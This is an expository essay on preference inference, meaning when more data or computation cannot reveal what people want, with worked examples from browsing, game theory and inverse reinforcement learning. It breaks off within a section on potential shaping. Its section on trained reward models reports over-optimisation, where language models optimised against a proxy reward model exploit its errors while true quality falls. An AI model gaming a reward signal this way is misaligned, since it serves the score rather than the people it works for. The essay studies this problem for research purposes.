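# Which preference inference problems more compute cannot solve

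## Preference inference with unlimited data and computation

Preference inference is the task of working out what people want from what they do, say or choose. Economists have practised it for decades as dynamic discrete choice, and machine-learning researchers practise it as inverse reinforcement learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that standard versions of the two are the same model, and gives examples of people who need preference inference. Labour economists observe workers choosing between job offers, and health researchers study treatment decisions to learn how physicians trade risk against benefit. Both want to learn the values behind the decisions, but their data record only the decisions.

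An everyday case comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. A party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Should the host refill it? Perhaps the guest loves chips and wants more. Or perhaps the guest is hoping that somebody will take the bowl away, and will go on eating for as long as it stands there. Both guests behave in the same way, and a host who reads the empty bowl as a wish makes matters worse for the second one. Watching a hundred more bowls disappear would not help, and neither would a faster way of analysing the notes. (With salad the host could refill the bowl fairly safely, but that is something the host knows about salad and did not learn from the bowl.)

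### Rewards, policies and behavioural models

Preference inference mostly uses three kinds of data. Demonstrations are records of people acting, such as driving logs or purchase histories. Comparisons are people's answers when asked which of two outcomes, or two stretches of behaviour, is better. Ratings are numbers people give to a single outcome or episode.

To reason about any of these, researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choices. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes each step count for less than the one before. At the party, the state might be how many chips remain and how full the guest is, and the actions are to take another chip or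 to stop.

A reward function R assigns a number to each step to represent what the person wants. The return of a course of events is the discounted sum of its rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. A policy specifies the probability of each action in every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Regret is the value that a person or machine loses by not acting in the best way. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Manski (2022) expresses the regret of a single action as the welfare from the best available action minus the welfare from the action taken, both measured in the true state of the world.

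None of this yet connects wants to data. The connection is a behavioural model, an assumed rule that says what data a person with given preferences would produce. When the data are actions, the part of the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, mistakes included, is the planner. The simplest planner always picks the best action. A more forgiving and very common one is the Boltzmann model, in which people usually pick the better option and err more often when the options are close. For a comparison between two outcomes with returns G₁ and G₂, it puts the probability of choosing the second at

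exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where β measures how reliable the person is. If the second outcome is better by 1, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time and a person with β = 5 more than 99% of the time.

Inference uses the behavioural model to work backwards from data to the rewards that could have produced them. The host who refills the bowl also uses a model, which is that people eat what they want to eat.

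### Sampling, computation and information

In a 1949 passage quoted in Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated two reasons why such an inference can fail, finite samples and lack of identification. He imagined an investigator who knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply. Whatever this investigator still cannot conclude is a problem of identification. More data of the same kind cannot solve it, and the only remedies are stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. Manski adds that identification is often the dominant difficulty in empirical work, although researchers habitually report exact answers anyway.

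Adding computation to Koopmans's two limits gives three. A sampling limit is one that more data of the same kind would remove. A computation limit arises when the data determine the answer but finding it takes too many steps. An information limit remains even with unlimited data and computation.

An engineer would see different signs of a sampling limit and a computation limit. Under a sampling limit, reward functions fitted to separate halves of the logs disagree, but they disagree less as the logs grow. Under a computation limit, the fit is still improving when the compute budget runs out, or an exhaustive search on a small version of the problem finds a better-fitting reward function than the production method did.

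An information limit is harder to notice because the system can do very well on every ordinary measure of success, including predicting new behaviour as accurately as possible. A second training run from a different random start may reveal the limit by returning a reward function that fits equally well but recommends something else. This won't happen if the method always breaks ties in the same way. A more reliable check is to search deliberately for a reward function that fits the data just as well but favours the opposite action.

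Prediction error curves are a poor guide to which preference inference problems more compute cannot solve. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives the familiar form of these curves for language models, with one term that shrinks as the model grows, one that shrinks as the data grow, and a floor that neither can lower. The floor measures how unpredictable the outcome is, not how much the data can reveal about preferences. If a guest always finishes the chips, the floor is zero because the outcome is perfectly predictable, but the host still does not know whether to refill the bowl.

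A failure that persists with more data can also come from a flawed method. Kang describes a standard way of fitting long-run values that squares an error estimated from a single observed next state. Squaring adds a variance term that stays the same size however long the log becomes. Two independent next states after the same state and action would remove the bias, but a log of past decisions does not supply them. The bias can therefore persist even where data and assumptions together determine the reward, and a corrected method avoids it. Because a plateau can come from the method, establishing an information limit requires showing two different preferences that produce the same data.

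### Two worlds with the same data

The browsing model of Kleinberg and colleagues yields an exact pair. A user looks at items one after another. After each item, with probability q, the user's considered self still wants more; otherwise it is done and gains nothing from further items. Also after each item, with probability p, an impulse carries the user on to the next one regardless. The user leaves when the considered self is done and no impulse comes. Working this through, the probability that a session lasts exactly n items is

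(1 − p)(1 − q) × (the sum of pⁱqʲ over all i and j, from 0 upwards, with i + j = n − 1).

Swapping p and q leaves the formula unchanged. For example, world A, with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, has the same distribution of session lengths as world B, with q = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Sessions average 11 items in both worlds, but the user wanted an average of 10 of those items in A and only 2 in B. A platform with unlimited session logs can learn that the two values are 0.9 and 0.5, but not which one is p and which is q.

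The difference matters for what the platform should do. Suppose each wanted item is worth 6 units to the user, and each item, wanted or not, uses up time worth 1. An average session then nets 60 − 11 = 49 in world A and 12 − 11 = 1 in world B. Since both are positive, users come back in both worlds, and attendance doesn't distinguish them. Suppose the platform can also add a pause after each item, which stops every impulse but annoys the user by 3 units per session. With the pause, a session nets 60 − 10 − 3 = 47 in A and 12 − 2 − 3 = 7 in B. A platform that cares only about its users should leave the pause out in A, where adding it gives a regret of 2, and add it in B, where omitting it gives a regret of 6.

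No procedure can reliably choose the right action in both worlds. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives the general argument. Consider any procedure, randomized or not, that maps data to an action. The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the procedure's output does too. Let x be the probability that it outputs the action that is right in A, and y the probability that it outputs the different action that is right in B. It cannot output both, so x + y is at most 1, and at least one of the two is at most 1/2. In the corresponding world, the procedure errs with probability at least 1/2. The proof doesn't depend on the amount of data or the running time, so the bound also covers any procedure that a bigger computer could run.

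Le Cam's inequality, which *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives among other results, extends the argument to worlds that differ slightly. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average probability of guessing the wrong one is at least ½(1 − d), where d is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the two worlds' probabilities for any one event. Suppose a guest who wants more chips reaches for the bowl on 60% of occasions, and one who does not on 50%. After one observation, the best possible guess is wrong 45% of the time. After 100 it is wrong about 16% of the time, and after 1,000 less than 0.1%. This error comes from limited sampling, so more observations reduce it toward zero. If the two percentages are equal, d is zero after any number of observations and the error stays at one half.

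The bound is a worst case. If 90% of a platform's users are in world A, leaving the pause out is right for 90% of them. That is a good reason to leave it out, but the 90% figure has to come from outside the logs. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the data's probabilities in the two worlds. Here that ratio is exactly 1, so even ten million sessions leave the odds for a given user unchanged, and the logs can't correct the 90% figure if it is wrong.

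The bound also applies only to the data at hand. Alpay and Alpay stress that reliable declarations of preference, interventions, or justified restrictions on the possible worlds can distinguish worlds that passive records cannot. In the browsing case, one experiment would be enough, since adding the pause for a day would reduce the average session to 10 items in world A and 2 in world B.

### The easy goal inference problem

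If an experiment can break the tie, the next question is what an investigator could learn from the results of every possible experiment. *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) gives a practical reason for considering this extreme. Data and computing power are growing fast, so a planner can treat them, and the predictive accuracy they make possible, as abundant, much as a driver crossing the United States does not plan the route around petrol stations. The planner should then focus on the parts of a problem that stay hard even when all three are unlimited. A commenter objected that some failures might appear only at vast scale, as quirks of an idealised algorithm. johnswentworth agreed that one algorithm's failure does not make a problem hard. The objection does not apply to an impossibility proof such as the two-world argument, because the proof covers every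 algorithm.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, described an idealized version of preference inference that he called the easy goal inference problem. An investigator has unlimited computation and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open.

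The table already contains the person's reply to every possible question, in every wording, so asking the person would add no information. It includes both the guest's answer about the chips and the different answer the guest would give the next morning, but it does not indicate which entries to believe.

This is also why better prediction does not help. The table already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. Christiano points out that the usual rule in machine learning, that more accurate models are better, leads only to exact imitation of the person, so a machine that copies the guest also eats the chips. To do better than the person by the person's own standards, the machine needs a theory of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". Accuracy cannot select the error model, because a theory that the guest ate the chips by mistake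 and a theory that the guest freely chose to eat them can predict the same behaviour.

Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to bring fairly good prediction of human behaviour, and some researchers now pursue that goal directly. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* argues that understanding the whole mind requires one integrated theory rather than separate ones such as prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose that does not cover how they learn or plan. A model of that kind would in effect fill in more of the lookup table, but Christiano's question assumes that the table is already complete.

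Even a full table would leave the browsing example unresolved. It would include the pause experiment, in which sessions shrink from 11 items to 2, but that result establishes world B only if the pause does nothing except stop impulses. The user could instead have wanted all 11 items and left because the pause was irritating. Calling the behaviour an "impulse" is also a judgement, and Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Most people would probably agree with them about potato chips, but this is still an assumption about whose wishes count, and no entry in the table supports it over the alternative.

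People infer one another's wishes far better than chance, so workable assumptions must exist. Christiano accepts this for narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where a simple error model (such as random noise with a lean towards better actions) is close enough to the truth. Christiano doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company, where people's mistakes are as complex as the rest of their thinking, and suspects that the eventual answer from cognitive science may be that the question "wasn't well defined". This doubt is a judgement, though an impossibility theorem covers the case in which the planner is wholly unknown.

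### When ambiguity is harmless

Ambiguity about preferences doesn't matter if every preference that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) turn this observation into a test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

Write f(R) for the unlimited data that a person with reward function R would produce, under some behavioural model. Write g(R) for whatever the investigator wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy. The data suffice for the decision exactly when, for any two reward functions,

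f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If the condition holds, the investigator can pick any reward function that fits the data, since it gives the same g as the true one. If it fails, two reward functions fit the same data but differ in g, and by the two-world argument any procedure for computing g is wrong at least half the time under one of them. If R₁ makes two actions equally good and R₂ favours one of them, the sets of best actions differ, but the action R₂ favours is right under both. The argument therefore applies to choosing an action only when no single action is best under both reward functions.

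An invariance is a change to the reward function that leaves f or g unchanged. The test is whether every invariance of the data is also an invariance of the decision. Skalse and colleagues catalogue the invariances of common data sources and common uses of the reward function.

The same data can be enough for one decision but not for another. Suppose a platform repeatedly sees which of two videos a user picks, but never sees the user choose to close the app. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the user picks the first video 88% of the time if the rewards are 3 and 1. The same is true if they are 0.5 and −1.5, because only the difference between the rewards affects the choice. The platform can still decide which video to show, since the first has the higher reward in both cases. But it can't determine whether the user would be better off doing something else with a reward of 2. The user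 should stay if the first pair of rewards is correct and leave if the second is, and the picks fit both pairs equally well. Data on the user's choices between the video and the other activity would distinguish the two pairs, assuming the same behavioural model.

Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object inherits all of that object's invariances, so further processing cannot distinguish reward functions that the data do not distinguish. If f(R₁) and f(R₂) are the same for two reward functions R₁ and R₂, then every summary, embedding or trained network that takes f as its only input is also the same for both.

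The condition covers all possible reward functions, so it can fail even when the preferences that fit a particular body of data agree on the best action. Alpay and Alpay define an ideal rule that returns an action if it is the single best one under every admissible model, and otherwise returns "unresolved". They warn that "unresolved" means identification failed and is not advice to wait, since waiting is itself an action that the person may or may not prefer.

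The test takes the behavioural model in f as given, so a pass can be misleading if that model is wrong. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely either optimal or Boltzmann-rational. If f assumes that guests eat what they want, the empty bowl unambiguously tells the host to refill it. If that assumption is wrong about the second guest, the host still refills the bowl and the guest keeps eating food they don't want.

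## Inference failures that more computation can repair

Suppose a party guest's preference is written as one of the 2¹²⁸ possible strings of 128 zeros and ones, and the last digit records whether the guest wants the chip bowl refilled. The guest's behaviour gives the host only a scrambled code of the string. The host knows the scrambling rule and can quickly scramble any string, but can recover the original only by scrambling candidate strings until one produces the same code.

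If the rule is one-to-one, each code comes from exactly one string, so the data determine the preference. The host will recognise the right string on reaching it, but computation limits the search. A machine that tests a billion billion strings per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

Now suppose the rule drops the last digit before scrambling. Each code then comes from two strings, one for a guest who wants a refill and one for a guest who doesn't. The same search finds both strings, but the code contains no evidence for one over the other, which is an information limit.

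Until the search ends, the host is equally stuck in both cases, so years of failed searching would not show that the guest's behaviour lacks the answer. This assumes that the one-to-one rule hides the last digit well, since some codes are hard to reverse as a whole but reveal single digits.

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, argues that the information a task exposes, rather than model size or choice of algorithm, limits what machine learning can achieve. The lowest level of Zhao's five-level scale contains tasks in which different hypotheses produce identical observations, which includes the code with the dropped digit but not the one-to-one code. Zhao accepts that some computable functions, including cryptographic ones, are unlearnable. Zhao also places the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, on the lowest level. It fits poorly there because the program's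 text determines the answer, and only a general method for working it out is missing.

### Information for an observer with limited time

A one-way function is a rule that is easy to apply and hard to reverse. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses such functions to build a theory of information for observers with limited computing time. Ordinary entropy measures, in bits, how much uncertainty remains for an observer with unlimited time. Given the one-to-one code, that observer has zero bits of uncertainty about the preference. Time-bounded entropy measures the uncertainty left by the best model that runs within a time limit, where "best" means the shortest combined description of the model and the data.

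For an unlimited observer, describing the string and then the code takes exactly as many bits as describing the code and then the string. Assuming that one-way permutations (one-to-one versions of these functions) exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that this equality fails for observers restricted to polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size). Describing the code first takes these observers more bits, by a margin that grows faster than the logarithm of the string's length. A record of behaviour can therefore determine a preference and still be nearly useless for inferring it with a realistic computer.

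One of their experiments shows both limits. They took a row of 32 binary cells and updated it four times by a fixed rule that is hard to reverse. They then hid the first h cells of the starting row and trained a language model to predict the final row from the rest. The model's error settled at h bits, the unavoidable uncertainty from the hidden cells. The computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model had to try all 2ʰ possible fillings. More computation would have improved a run that stopped early, but no amount would have taken the error below h bits.

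### Planning, Bayesian inference and games

Preference inference can require heavy computation even though people don't scramble their preferences on purpose. One reason is planning. To test a candidate reward function, an investigator often has to work out what a person with that reward function would do.

This takes little computation if the investigator can list the states. The textbook method, value iteration, starts with a guess at each state's long-run value and repeatedly replaces it with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps cut it to under 1% of its starting size. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that takes around 440 million multiplications, or less than a second on an ordinary computer. A million candidate reward functions would take about half a day at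 ten billion multiplications per second.

The computation required grows rapidly when each state is a combination of facts, since thirty yes-or-no facts already make more than a billion states. Planning is harder still when the person sees only part of the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning over a fixed number of steps is then PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, which include many scheduling and routing problems. Most computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time method solves NP-complete problems, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

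The investigator can avoid planning for every candidate reward function if they know the person's whole policy and the transition probabilities. The value of following that policy is then a linear function of the rewards, so the condition that no single change of action would do better becomes a list of linear inequalities. Standard software can solve these in polynomial time, but a reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, so a solution may not be informative about the person's preferences.

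Attaching a probability to each preference can take a lot of computation even without a planning problem. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in general Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables that influence one another. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, finds that inference can be hard even with very few possibilities. Liu considers a decision-maker who has a program that simulates the signals each hidden state produces, but no table of their probabilities. A host with a good model of a guest's behaviour is in this position, with the guest's preference as the hidden state and the guest's behaviour as the signal.

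Liu proves that no polynomial-time method always picks the best action under every such program, unless one action is best for every preference. The proof assumes only that P ≠ PP, which is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP. It turns a logical formula into a behavioural model in which the best action depends on whether more than half of all possible inputs satisfy the formula. The choice is hard even with only two preferences and two possible behaviours.

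Settling for a roughly good action does not help if the guarantee must hold after every possible behaviour. Suppose refilling the bowl is worth 10 if the guest loves chips and 2 if the guest is trying to stop, while removing it is worth 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. A host who always removes the bowl gets at least 40% of the best achievable value in either case. By Liu's theorem, if P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic rule can guarantee even 41% after every behaviour under every behavioural model.

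These are worst cases over all behavioural models, and many real models are far easier. Liu also shows that sampling works when the number of possible behaviours is modest and the host needs only a good result on average. The host simulates many guests, keeps those who behaved like the real one, and picks the action that would have served them best. With 10,000 simulated guests, the host has about 1,000 per type if it sorts behaviour into ten types, but probably no exact match for the real guest if it records 128 separate yes-or-no choices.

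Recovering utilities is harder in games because each player's best action depends on what the others do. With n players and m actions each, a full payoff table needs an entry for each of the mⁿ combinations of actions. With five actions each, 10 players have almost 10 million combinations and 20 players have about 95 trillion. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) points out that no method is tractable for games in general, because writing down the payoffs alone takes too long. When the game has a known compact structure and the players' expected utilities are easy to compute, a manageable number of linear constraints describes every payoff function that fits the observations.

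*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) expands the set of inference problems that can be solved efficiently. It treats inference as a contest in which one side proposes payoffs that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium, and the other looks for a player who could gain by deviating. When the players' possible gains from deviating are a convex function of the unknown payoff parameters, standard optimisation methods solve the problem in polynomial time. Only three of the nine earlier approaches in the paper's comparison ran in polynomial time. The new method also covers Markov games, in which play moves through a sequence of states, under somewhat stronger conditions.

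The speed does not make the answer unique. Goktas and colleagues note that a game with the same payoff for every outcome fits any behaviour, since nobody can gain by deviating. They follow the common practice of restricting the payoffs to a chosen family, which is an assumption about preferences that has to come from outside the data. Their method predicted Spanish electricity prices better than a standard forecasting model, but a good price forecast does not show that the recovered payoffs are the traders' real ones.

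### The cost of reaching agreement

People can also state their preferences and correct a machine's guesses, so inference depends partly on communication. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies N people and machines that exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates for each of M objectives are within ε of one another. By Nayebi's theorem, some of these problems require on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits of communication even when every participant has unlimited computing power.

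The counting argument appears in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025). Two parties each hold a private number from a large range and must agree on a scaled sum. If one party sends only t bits, it can sort its number into at most 2ᵗ groups, and the chance of agreement within ε is at most 2ε × 2ᵗ. For ε = 0.01 and a 90% chance of success, t must be at least 6. A faster computer doesn't help, because the other party has the missing number.

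The argument for two parties looks sound, but the step to N² does not, because the 2025 proof adds up the bits needed for every pair even though one message can serve many pairs. With 100 participants and the same ε and chance of success, that sum is more than 27,000 bits. But one participant could collect a 14-bit summary from each of the others and send each of them the total in another 14 bits, using fewer than 3,000 bits. The growth with M does not depend on this step.

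Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and recommends agreeing on a short list. This conclusion holds only if the number of objectives, M, is enormous, because the communication required rises in proportion to M and no faster. The objectives must also be unrelated, as they are in the proof. If someone's views on privacy help to predict their views on surveillance, the second objective requires less communication than the first. More messages would remove the difficulty, so it is closer to a sampling limit than to an information limit.

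Nayebi gives a protocol that lets participants with limited computing power reach agreement, but very slowly. With two participants, one objective and loose tolerances, the upper bound on the protocol's number of steps has about 19 trillion digits, though other protocols could be much faster. Nayebi also cites a 2003 result by the economist Robin Hanson that when agents with limited computing power try to reason as ideal Bayesians, their disagreements come from the computation and not from differing information. Two analysts with the same logs may therefore disagree about what users want because neither has finished the calculation.

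*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a person and a model can reach agreement with much less computation when less is required of them. The two take turns predicting an outcome. Each one's predictions only need to be right on average, given its own current prediction and the other's last one. They need at most 1,000 rounds to agree within 0.1 on 90% of days, however complicated the world is. If they only need to agree on an action to within 0.1 in value, 100 rounds are enough.

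Preference inference lacks the outcome feedback that this protocol uses. In Collina and colleagues' model, both parties observe the true outcome at the end of each day and can check their predictions against it. A doctor and a diagnostic model eventually learn whether the patient had the disease, but nobody observes a guest's true reward function. The version in which the parties agree on actions also takes as given the person's utility function, which preference inference is meant to find.

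### Simulated people

A sufficiently good model of human behaviour could predict people's answers without anyone asking them. For example, it could predict how a user would rate a video they never watched, or what a guest would say about the chips tomorrow morning. These predictions can be useful when asking is expensive or intrusive. They draw on patterns in existing data, including other people's answers, that a simpler method would have missed.

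The data processing inequality, a standard result that Finzi and colleagues discuss at length, puts a ceiling on this. Let W be a person's preference, X all the data available to the simulator and Y its simulated answers. If the simulator computes Y from X, with or without random numbers, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. Simulated answers therefore cannot carry more information about the preference than the data behind them.

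Finzi and colleagues argue that the inequality misleads people about synthetic data because it assumes an observer with unlimited time. An observer with limited time can learn a great deal when something else works out the consequences of existing data. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess from the rules and its own games. Similarly, a simulator can help an investigator overcome a computation limit. It can also ease a sampling limit if its data include evidence that the investigator was not using.

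In the browsing example, suppose a platform trains a simulator on the session logs alone and uses it to predict how long sessions would last with a pause after each item. The logs fit worlds A and B equally well, so whether the simulator predicts 10 items or 2 depends on the assumptions built into it. If its training data also included pause experiments on similar users, its prediction could be well founded, but the experiments would have supplied the missing evidence.

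Treating simulated answers as new observations creates false confidence. Suppose 30 of 50 real users say they want shorter sessions. The estimate is 60%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Adding 5,000 simulated answers and applying the usual formula would shrink the reported standard error to 0.7 points, even though the real data still come from only 50 users.

johnswentworth observes that even when prediction takes little compute, the hard part of most data problems is turning the real objective into a prediction problem and collecting the data it needs. A perfect simulator would still not solve Christiano's "easy goal inference problem".

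### Tests on trained reward models

AI developers face these limits when they train reward models, networks that learn from people's comparisons to score a language model's responses. The developers then push the language model towards high-scoring responses. If the reward model has errors, strong optimisation tends to exploit them, and true quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising, a problem called over-optimisation.

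In the classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large, fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, so they could check every optimised response against the true reward. Gold reward rose at first and then fell as the language model moved further from its starting point. Larger proxies reached higher peak gold rewards with the same amount of data, so a lack of information in the comparisons cannot explain all of the smaller proxies' failures.

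However, model size is an imperfect measure of computation. A larger pretrained model has also learned more from its pretraining text, so its advantage may come partly from that text rather than from better use of the comparisons.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) studied several reward models trained on the same comparisons, rather than models of different sizes. They found that models which performed alike on familiar responses could score an optimised language model's responses very differently. Averaging the scores or taking the lowest reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because all the models shared some errors. The disagreement shows that this number of comparisons was not enough to determine the scores for the optimised model's responses. It doesn't show whether more comparisons would have been enough, and the shared errors show that agreement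 between models does not guarantee correct scores.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the role of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. In their simplified model, the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and K the permitted distance between the optimised language model and the original (measured as KL divergence). The average gain in true reward is then at most

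σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data part of the bound arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others. At best, one can pick the top relevant response that appeared in a comparison, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. With p = 0.001 and no restriction from K, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6σ, and ten times as many allow 4.2σ.

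This ceiling applies however the proxy is fitted, so it is a sampling limit that more comparisons can raise but more computation cannot. However, the independence assumption rules out learning about one response from a similar one. Reward models are trained in order to generalise in this way, so the exact ceiling should not be applied to real systems.

The experiments are closer to practice. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each of 128 new prompts, they then selected the response the proxy scored highest among up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the best gain in gold reward closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992), though log M fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990). The square-root form also fitted the larger proxies, so a nearly sevenfold increase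 in size did not change the general shape of the curve.

The proxies differed in training length and prompt variety as well as in the amount of data. Each proxy made one pass through its comparisons in batches of 600, so the one with the least data got a single training update and the one with the most got 500. The number of prompts also grew with the dataset, from two to 1,000. Some of the gain at the low end may therefore come from extra training or more varied prompts rather than from the number of comparisons. Training the small-data proxies for longer would help separate these effects.

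Real comparison data also vary in quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports training the same kind of reward model on nearly all the popular open preference datasets, separately and combined. None of these models beat one trained on the project's own curated mixture, and the paper concludes that adding more preference pairs is not enough. The cause could be mislabelled pairs, or annotators who followed different standards. A plateau in performance as data grows is therefore not always an information limit, since better-chosen data got past this one.

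None of these designs could have detected the deepest problems of preference inference, because a gold model has a definite reward function and labels comparisons by a known rule. It either always picks the better response or errs at random in a known way. Unlike the choices of the guest with the chips, its labels never depart from its reward function for reasons the experimenters don't know.

### Holding the data fixed and raising computation

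To find out which limit applies, a developer can combine the strengths of these experiments. The procedure below varies computation and data separately and measures disagreement on the decision that matters.

1. Fix the data, the behavioural model and the decision, such as which of two responses to show. Set aside some of the data for testing.
2. Fit many reward models at several levels of computation, for example with 1, 4 and 16 times as many training steps. Vary the random starts, and the pretraining runs too if possible. If longer training harms the fit on the test data, stop each run at its best point.
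3. At each level, keep the models whose test fit is practically as good as the best one found. Discarding the rest matters, because a badly fitted model can disagree for uninteresting reasons.
4. Count how often the remaining models recommend different actions, and calculate how much value would be lost by following one if another were true. Comparing raw scores would be misleading, since adding 5 to every score changes no recommendation.
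5. Repeat with more data of the same kind.

| More computation, same data | More data of the same kind | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fit improves and disagreement falls | Not needed yet | Computation |
| Fit levels off and disagreement remains | Disagreement falls | Sampling |
| Fit levels off and disagreement remains | Disagreement remains | Information, or a flaw in the method |

On the browsing logs from world A, short runs of the procedure from random starts would give scattered estimates of p and q. Longer runs would gather at two points that fit equally well, one with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9 and the other with the values swapped. About half the runs would imply that the pause should be added, and half that it should be left out. More sessions would make the two points sharper but never merge them. The starts need to vary because a developer whose runs all started with q above p would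 find only one of the points and might mistake the agreement between runs for certainty.

A planted test can help a developer tell whether the fit has levelled off because it is as good as possible or because the search is stuck. The developer chooses a reward function, generates artificial data from it with the assumed behavioural model, and runs the usual fitting method on those data. If the planted reward function fits clearly better than anything the method found, the search is failing. If the method returns a different reward function that fits just as well but recommends another action, the artificial data do not settle the decision, at least in that quantity.

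A planted test can still miss an information limit if a computation limit makes the search fail first. With the scrambled codes, the search would fail to find a planted string whether or not the rule drops the last digit. The host could tell these cases apart by shrinking the problem from 128 digits to 16, which leaves only 65,536 strings, few enough for a laptop to try them all almost instantly. The search returns one string if the rule is one-to-one and two if it drops the last digit. The host can expect the same result at full size, provided the small rule loses information in the same way as the large one.

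## Different rewards behind the same rational behaviour

Suppose the investigator knows exactly how a person's preferences turn into actions, including how often the person makes mistakes. That answers Christiano's main question of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Even then, many reward functions usually fit the person's behaviour, even if the investigator watches forever.

The problem is older than machine learning. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman, a control theorist, asked whether an optimal controller's actions reveal the costs it minimises, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave inverse reinforcement learning its standard form in 2000. They assumed a known environment, a person whose every action is optimal, and a reward R(s) that depends only on the state s. Their theorem, which Amin and Singh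 (2016) restate in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of following the policy from each state. These are the linear inequalities from the discussion of planning, which hold when no single change of action would do better.

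Infinitely many reward functions satisfy these inequalities. Ng and Russell picked one by making the observed actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible, with a penalty on large rewards. This rule breaks the tie but adds no evidence. Amin and Singh tried it on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tested 100 random mazes with ten settings of the penalty. When the rule was given only one maze to learn from, the inferred reward for at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and penalty.

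Later work also uses noisy planners. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three most common planners: the optimal one and two noisy ones. The noisy planners are easiest to describe with the advantage A(s, a). This is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of acting optimally straight away. The best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. A Boltzmann-rational person picks action a with probability proportional to

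exp(βA(s, a)).

The maximum causal entropy (MCE) planner has a similar form, but it adds a small benefit for variety in the person's future choices, which changes the long-run values somewhat.

### Potential shaping

A person with a discount factor of 0.9 lives either in a rented flat (state s) or in a house by the sea (state t). Each year the person stays or moves. Staying in the house gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0.

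Potential shaping changes these rewards without changing the behaviour. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state, and replaces the reward for going from s to s′ by action a with

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is 0 for the flat and 10 for the house, the reward for moving into the house becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the reward for staying there becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

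| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Advantage under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat to house | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Stay in flat | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
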